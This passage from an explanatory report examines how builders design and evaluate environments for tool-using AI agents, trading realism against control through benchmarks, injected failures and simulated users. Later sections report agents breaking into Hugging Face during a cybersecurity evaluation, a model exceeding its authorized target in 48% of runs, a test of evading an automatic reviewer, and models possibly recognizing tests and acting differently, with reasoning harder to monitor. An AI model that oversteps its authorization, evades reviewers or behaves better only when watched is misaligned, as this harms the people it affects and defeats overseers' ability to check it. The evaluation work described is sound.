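Reproducing another paper's training adds a further source of error. *Agent-World* (2026) reports a score of 61.8% on *τ²-Bench* for its 8-billion-parameter model. The original code was not public, so Yu and colleagues built their own version, which scored 9.3%. Their test included 97 hard banking tasks, but even on retail tasks their version completed only 14%. Scores also differ between papers on ACEBench-Agent, where Qwen3-8B scored 60.0% with reasoning switched on in *EnvScaler* (2026) but 29.1% in the tests by Sun and colleagues.

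### What the comparisons can isolate

The best-supported conclusion is that single-domain and cross-domain examples are not interchangeable. With training sets of nearly equal size, each kind did better on a different benchmark, which would be unlikely if cross-domain examples had the same effect as additional single-domain ones. The controlled exercises also show that a model trained on single steps can still be unable to chain them.

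None of the comparisons isolates the effect of crossing between services. Cross-domain examples also tend to have more steps, more tools or more text, and many may contain no dependency between services. An agent might learn just as much from long single-domain tasks in which each step uses the result of the one before.

CrossEnv's two-environment tasks average 4.84 steps, almost the same as the 4.73 for its single-environment tasks. Training the same checkpoint separately on equal numbers of each would largely rule out one of these differences, task length, as an explanation.

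To separate the other causes, a builder could write four training sets in the style of Ana's requests:

| Training set | Services | Does a later call need an earlier result? |
|---|---|---|
| Price of one visit, and a claim for another with the details supplied | One medical-billing service | Only within each errand |
| The same two errands | Clinic and insurer | Only within each errand |
| A claim that needs the visit's date and price | One medical-billing service | Yes, from visit to claim |
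| The same claim | Clinic and insurer | Yes, from visit to claim |

All four sets would have the same number of examples, the same tools and about the same number of calls. The builder would train a copy of one model on each set, then test every copy on new claims that need both services. If the third and fourth copies did equally well, and better than the other two, the benefit would come from practicing the dependency, which the builder could teach within a single service. If the fourth did best, crossing between services would have taught the model something beyond the dependency.

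## Balancing realism against control

An agent that files Ana's claim correctly with an invented insurer might still fail with a real one, which may change its forms, respond slowly or have two records for the same member. But a builder can't file 780 test claims with a real insurer or reset it after each attempt. Every environment is therefore a compromise between realism (how closely it resembles real use) and control (how far the builder can set, reset, repeat and check what happens in it).

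### Where the two conflict

Only some kinds of realism make an environment harder to control. Realism involves at least the data, the behavior of the tools, the users and the mix of requests. Control means the builder can reset the environment, get the same result from the same actions, adjust the difficulty, check outcomes with code, and keep test agents away from real accounts.

| Part of realism | Compatible with control | In conflict with control |
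|---|---|---|
| Data | Missing fields, old entries, similar names | Real patients' records, which agents might expose or alter |
| Tool behavior | Real argument lists and error messages | Live services that change between runs |
| Users | Short, vague or mistaken messages | Real people, who never have the same conversation twice |
| Mix of requests | The same proportions as in real use | Almost nothing |

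The mix of requests can affect a score as much as the tools do. Suppose an agent correctly answers 95% of questions about existing claims but correctly files only 40% of new ones. It would score 67.5% on a test with equal numbers of each. If 90% of the insurer's real requests are questions, the agent will succeed 89.5% of the time. The builder can fix this without giving up any control by reporting a separate score for each kind of request, so that anyone can calculate the average for a different mix.

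An environment can also be realistic in one respect and artificial in another. *MCPMark* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on real software, including the note-taking service Notion and the code-hosting site GitHub. But its instructions average 289 words, and the examples in the paper list the steps in order. Ana's request, "Please claim my last clinic visit on my insurance", has nine words. By contrast, the prompts in the MCP-Atlas benchmark describe goals in plain language and never name a tool, according to *Open Sourcing MCP Atlas* by Scale, the AI data company that built it. However, each MCP-Atlas task takes only three to six tool calls, compared with an average of 17 in MCPMark.

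### What generated worlds leave out

Builders simplify generated worlds to prevent failures that are not the agent's fault. Sun and colleagues make every parameter of every tool required, so agents are less likely to omit arguments or make up default values. A real claim form usually has optional fields, and part of filling it in is deciding which ones apply. Limiting the policies to attributes in the database also leaves out the judgment calls that real policies require, such as whether a treatment was medically necessary. Because the clock is fixed, a claim can't expire while the agent waits for Ana to reply.

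The data are also cleaner than real records. Scripts fill the tables with invented names and dates, then pair records that fit together, for example by matching a doctor's department to the appointment's. Tools that change the database offer a preview, so an agent can see the effect of an action, such as filing a claim, before taking it. In these environments, almost nothing goes wrong unless the agent makes a mistake.

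A builder could restore some real-world irregularities and still be able to reset and replay the task exactly. For example, the insurer's form could have an optional field for a referral number, the clinic could have a duplicate entry for Ana's visit, and the clock could advance by one minute with each tool call.

A mistaken idea of how a service works is harder to correct. Yuan and colleagues warn that synthesized environments may inherit assumptions from their generator. If a language model assumes that an insurance claim needs only a date and an amount, it will build this assumption into the tool, policy, task and verifier. These parts will be consistent with one another, so no internal check will reveal that a real insurer also requires a diagnosis code.

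*ToolSpace* (2026) raises a similar objection, that when a tool and its database are both invented, the tool's arguments may not follow the logic of any real interface. Its pipeline takes tools and the connections between them from recorded calls to real tools. It generates data only where a task needs it and still checks each task by replaying it. This makes the interfaces more realistic without requiring a live service for every run.

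Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their generated environments may simplify real services, which have changing interfaces, noisy responses and complicated business rules. They say that transfer to services with changing data and conditions needs further testing.

In return, builders get many environments at low cost. CrossEnv uses about 4,000 tokens on environments per candidate task, which would cost about 20 cents as output at the price in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for one of its leading models. Yu and colleagues note that long workflows across environments require a larger initial investment.

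### Authored worlds and real software

People can also write a set of services together. AppWorld, released in 2024, is a simulated world of apps and fictional people. ARE, a platform released in 2025, generates data for several apps in order of dependency, so that their data is consistent.

Researchers disagree about how realistic such worlds are. Yuan and colleagues count AppWorld among the independently authored systems with realistic tools and rules, though they say a builder has to adapt how these systems reset, run and check tasks. Wu and colleagues object that AppWorld and similar environments use custom interfaces that do not behave like production systems. Both judgments can be right, since Yuan and colleagues compare these systems with generated worlds, while Wu and colleagues compare them with the products people use.

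MCPMark's 127 tasks each took three to five hours of expert work, or roughly 380 to 640 hours in total. Ten experts worked with two AI agents, one to propose tasks and one to help carry them out. For each task, an expert and an agent explored a prepared starting state, wrote an instruction and made it harder over several rounds. The agent drafted a verifier, and the expert then altered the final state by hand to test whether the verifier could distinguish success from failure. Each task uses only one of five environments, so none of this work went into joining services.

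The table compares MCPMark with two other benchmarks that use real tools. Toolathlon (the Tool Decathlon) covers 17 applications. Its score comes from LLM Stats' *Toolathlon* page, which tracks 20 models.

| Benchmark | Size | Typical length | Highest reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCPMark | 127 tasks, 5 servers | 17 tool calls | 52.6% (GPT-5, at publication) |
| Toolathlon | 32 servers, 604 tools | 27 rounds | 59.9% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
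| MCP-Atlas | 1,000 tasks, 36 servers, 220 tools | 3–6 tool calls | 83.6% |

These scores do not show which design is hardest for agents, because the tasks differ in length and the models were released at different times. GPT-5 is far behind current models, and Claude Opus 4.8 is no longer Anthropic's strongest model.

As with *τ²-Bench*, scores on MCP-Atlas depend on how researchers run it. The original paper, *MCP-Atlas* (2026), reports a best score of 62.3%, from Claude Opus 4.5. In April 2026, Scale replaced the judge that scores the answers, added retries for temporary tool errors, changed the limit from 20 turns to 100 tool calls, and then rescored all the models on its leaderboard. The rise in the best score to 83.6% may therefore reflect these changes as well as better models.

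Retrying after temporary errors makes the evaluation somewhat less realistic, since a customer's agent may also meet such errors. But without retries, one model could lose points because a server happened to be down during its run. Whether to retry depends on what the score is for. An operator needs to know how often the whole system fails, including the servers, while someone choosing between two models wants to exclude failures that neither model caused.

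Developers also run MCP-Atlas with their own harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools. CodingFleet's *MCP Atlas Leaderboard*, a vendor's collection of these results, lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 82.2% with Anthropic's harness. With Z.AI's harness, it scores about 77.8%, less than one point above Z.AI's own model, GLM-5.2. Changing the harness therefore affected Opus's score by more than the gap between the two models.

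Real tools also make it harder to isolate the agent. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A builder can reduce this risk by cutting off internet access, but this rules out every task that needs a live website. OpenAI's launch results for GPT-6 Astra include a partial-credit score of 72.6% on the offline part of OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use benchmark.

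### Adding failures without losing control

Live services fail at unpredictable times, but a builder can also cause failures on purpose. Xi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *C-World*, place a program between the agent and 5,571 real tools, using accounts created for testing. The program normally passes on each call and its result, but it can intervene in three ways:

- **Tool failures:** the call times out, exceeds a rate limit or finds the service unavailable.
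- **State drift:** the result arrives late or damaged, or the service's state has changed, for example because a session has expired.
- **New constraints:** the user adds a preference or changes a deadline partway through.

In one run, a legislation search failed with a "service unavailable" error, and the agent retried with a narrower query. In another, a flight search returned "not found", so the agent switched to a different flight service. The program also cut a company's financial statements from about 36,500 characters to 30,000 and marked the cut, and the agent continued with the shortened text.

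Xi and colleagues give every model the same total number of each kind of intervention (an "adversity budget") but randomize when each one occurs. This is fairer than waiting for real outages, though it does not make the test equally hard for every model. Qwen3-235B averaged 11 tool calls per task and GPT-4o-mini 52, so three failures per task would affect 27% of Qwen3-235B's calls but only 6% of GPT-4o-mini's. A builder could instead tie each failure to a point in the errand, such as the first attempt to file Ana's claim.

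The results also depend on what counts as recovery. Xi and colleagues measure how often the agent's next turn works after a failure (recovery) and how often the agent switches to another plan (flexibility). The models in the table are now old:

| Model | Recovery after timeout | Flexibility after timeout | Recovery after state drift | Flexibility after state drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 85% | 94% | 55% |
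| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88% | 46% | 85% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 71% | 98% | 51% |
| GPT-5.2 | 62% | 70% | 98% | 30% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42% | 53% | 55% | 33% |

Xi and colleagues describe state drift as the hardest problem for all models, but three of the five had a higher recovery rate after drift than after a timeout. One likely reason is that a later call can still run on wrong data. If the clinic's tool returns $204 instead of $240, the insurer will accept the claim, and the agent will appear to have recovered unless the evaluation checks the final amount.

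Timeouts need a similar check. If Ana's claim times out, the insurer may or may not have recorded it. An agent that retries without checking might file two claims, so the builder should test both cases and give the agent a tool for listing existing claims. An agent that files a duplicate then fails the requirement of exactly one new claim.

Services also change over months. *The World Won't Stay Still* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) represents a shop's data and tools as a graph and changes the shop by editing the graph. An edit can add a feature such as a wish list, combine several lookups into one tool, or remove a service. For example, if the address book closes for maintenance, the agent has to ask the customer for an address. A coding agent updates the programs and their tests to match each edit. The researchers made 200 versions and 3,000 tasks from one shop. Because every edit is explicit,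 a builder can give two agents the same sequence of changes, which would be impossible with a live shop.

### Whether simulated tools predict results on real ones

A language model can also simulate the tools. Yu and colleagues list Simia (2025) as an example. According to their comparison, Simia supports tasks across several environments, but its tools don't run on working code and no program checks the outcomes.

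C-World has a similar mode called the World Engine. The model receives the agent's call, the tool's argument list, a card describing how tools of that kind respond, and a log of the session. It then writes a plausible result. This works even for tools that nobody has built. But if the log is the only record of Ana's visit, the price stays at $240 only if the model reads the log correctly.

Xi and colleagues ran the same 50 tasks with live and simulated tools and compared how nine models ranked. They report a Spearman correlation of 0.883, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. With $n$ models and a difference of $d_i$ places for model $i$, the formula is

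$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Their results contain two live rankings, one after the first turn and one by overall score:

| Model | Simulated tools | Live tools, first turn | Live tools, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| GLM-4.6V | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 7 | 6 | 8 |
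| GPT-OSS-120B | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The squared differences between the first two columns of ranks add up to 14, which gives the reported Spearman correlation of 0.883. The squared differences between the simulated ranking and the overall live ranking add up to 48, which gives a correlation of only 0.60. Without GPT-4o-mini, which ranked last every time, that correlation falls to 0.43.

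The simulation therefore predicted how models would start a task better than how they would finish it. GPT-5.2 ranked third with simulated tools but seventh with live ones, where it often started well but stopped before finishing. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model with live tools, ranked fourth in the simulation. Someone using the simulation to choose a model for long tasks would have picked Claude Opus 4.5, which was close to the best with live tools, but might also have preferred GPT-5.2 to Gemini 3 Pro.

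This experiment concerns tools that a language model simulates on the fly. Generated environments with real code and databases are more consistent, which might make them better or worse at predicting live results. The best evidence about them comes from training, which clearly shows that practice in synthesized environments can help with real services. Training only on synthesized environments raised the score of Yuan and colleagues' model on MCP-Atlas from 16.9% to 50.6%. Adding their examples from authored systems raised it to 52.8%, or two more of the 89 tasks. Further training on comparisons between good and bad decisions, again in synthesized environments, raised it to 56.2%.

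But the benefit does not extend to all synthetic data. Xi and colleagues trained two small models on ToolACE, which contains 11,300 synthetic examples of tool calls. Both improved on BFCL, one from 20% to 27% and the other from 18% to 29%. On MCP-Universe, which uses real servers, their scores fell from 4.4% to 2.2% and from 6.4% to 3.3%. Training on examples from real servers in the Toucan dataset raised both models' scores on both benchmarks, though that set was about ten times as large. The MCP-Universe scores are so low that a few tasks could account for the drops, but the results show that a gain on an artificial test need not carry over to real servers.

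Neither training result shows that scores in a synthetic environment predict scores on a real service. To test that, a builder would need to give many agents matched tasks in both settings. The builder should compare success rates as well as rankings, because an agent could rank first in both settings and still succeed 90% of the time in the synthetic environment but 50% of the time on the real service.

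### Whether simulated users behave like people

Builders also have to decide how much freedom to give a simulated user. Li and colleagues write an instruction for each stage of the conversation, so that the user makes each request at the right time. Each instruction has its own success criteria, which makes the conversation easy to check. Sun and colleagues let a language model improvise from private facts. Improvised conversations are more varied, but the user may make mistakes, as the simulated users in *VitaBench* sometimes did.

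In either design, the simulated user may not behave like a real customer. A simulated Ana answers every question immediately and never loses patience. An agent that asks her ten questions before filing the claim may get a perfect score, while a real customer might give up after four. The simulation would then overrate agents that ask too many questions, so it could rank agents incorrectly as well as misstate their success rates.

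Researchers sometimes check their automated judges against people without doing the same for their automated users. Xi and colleagues had people rank agents' work on 40 requests. The best automated judge's rankings correlated with people's at 0.76, almost the same as the 0.77 between one person and another. This supports the judge's scoring of the transcripts, but it does not show that a real user would have written the same messages as the automated one.

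A builder could compare simulated users with people by giving both the same private facts and having them talk to the same agent. If the agent succeeds 70% of the time with simulated users and 60% with people, about 200 conversations of each kind would make the difference roughly twice its standard error. Reading the failed conversations would then show whether people omit details, change their minds or misunderstand the agent's questions. The builder could write those habits into the simulated user's instructions and still be able to repeat the test.

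### Whether agents recognize a test

An artificial environment contains many clues that it is artificial. The customer's identifier may be usr-001, the date may never change, and every record may be consistent with the others. Using real software does not remove such clues. In one MCPMark task, the agent has to log in at a web address that contains the benchmark's name.

Recognizing a test matters only if the agent then acts differently. The agent might be unusually careful because it expects someone to check its work, which would make it look safer than it is in use. Or it might guess the date of Ana's visit because no real money is involved, which would make it look worse than it is.

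After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible cybersecurity task would go beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The newer model may have learned to respect limits, or it may have become better at recognizing this kind of test, and its score cannot rule out either explanation. In a separate internal test, GPT-6 Astra never tried to get around a refusal by an automatic reviewer, even when OpenAI had made the reviewer easy to evade. This result supports the first explanation, but a model that recognized the first test might recognize this one too.

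A builder can read the model's reasoning for signs that it has recognized the test, but OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. The builder can also compare the agent's behavior on two versions of each task, one with the usual clues and one with ordinary identifiers, a moving clock and some untidy records. If the agent asked Ana to confirm her claim in 95% of runs with the clues and 80% without them, the clues would be affecting its behavior, whatever it wrote in its reasoning. Changing the clues should not make the task harder, since a duplicate record could cause mistakes by itself. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence that the agent hadn't recognized the test, because it might be using clues that the builder left in both versions.

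### Matching the design to the purpose

Control matters most for debugging, so a generated or authored world is usually the best choice. If an agent claims $192 instead of $240, the builder can restore the same database, change only the wording of the plan and run the task again. With a live insurer, a new form or a slow server could also affect the result. The invented insurer only has to be realistic enough to reproduce the mistake.

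To rank models, the builder needs to test them all with the same tasks, users and harness, and with enough attempts to distinguish close scores. Real software that starts from a prepared state, as in MCPMark, is a good compromise because it avoids invented interfaces and gives every model the same starting point. A generated world can produce more tasks for the same money, but it is best to confirm the resulting ranking on a smaller set of real services. C-World's results are a reason not to rank models using tools simulated by a language model, at least for long tasks.

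Predicting how an agent will perform in deployment requires the most realism, including the same mix of requests it will receive there. No public benchmark has a particular insurer's forms, rules and customers, so an insurer could start with a copy of its own software, test accounts and a random sample of past requests with the personal details changed. It could also add timeouts and planned changes to the forms, so that the prediction covers more than normal conditions.

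The insurer could then let the agent prepare real claims while an employee approves each one. If the employee corrects 12 of the first 200, the estimated error rate is 6%, with a margin of about three percentage points. The employee's approval protects customers, but the insurer can no longer reset the task or give another agent the same conversation. When the agent makes a mistake, the builder can reproduce the mistake by copying the relevant records and rules into the test environment.
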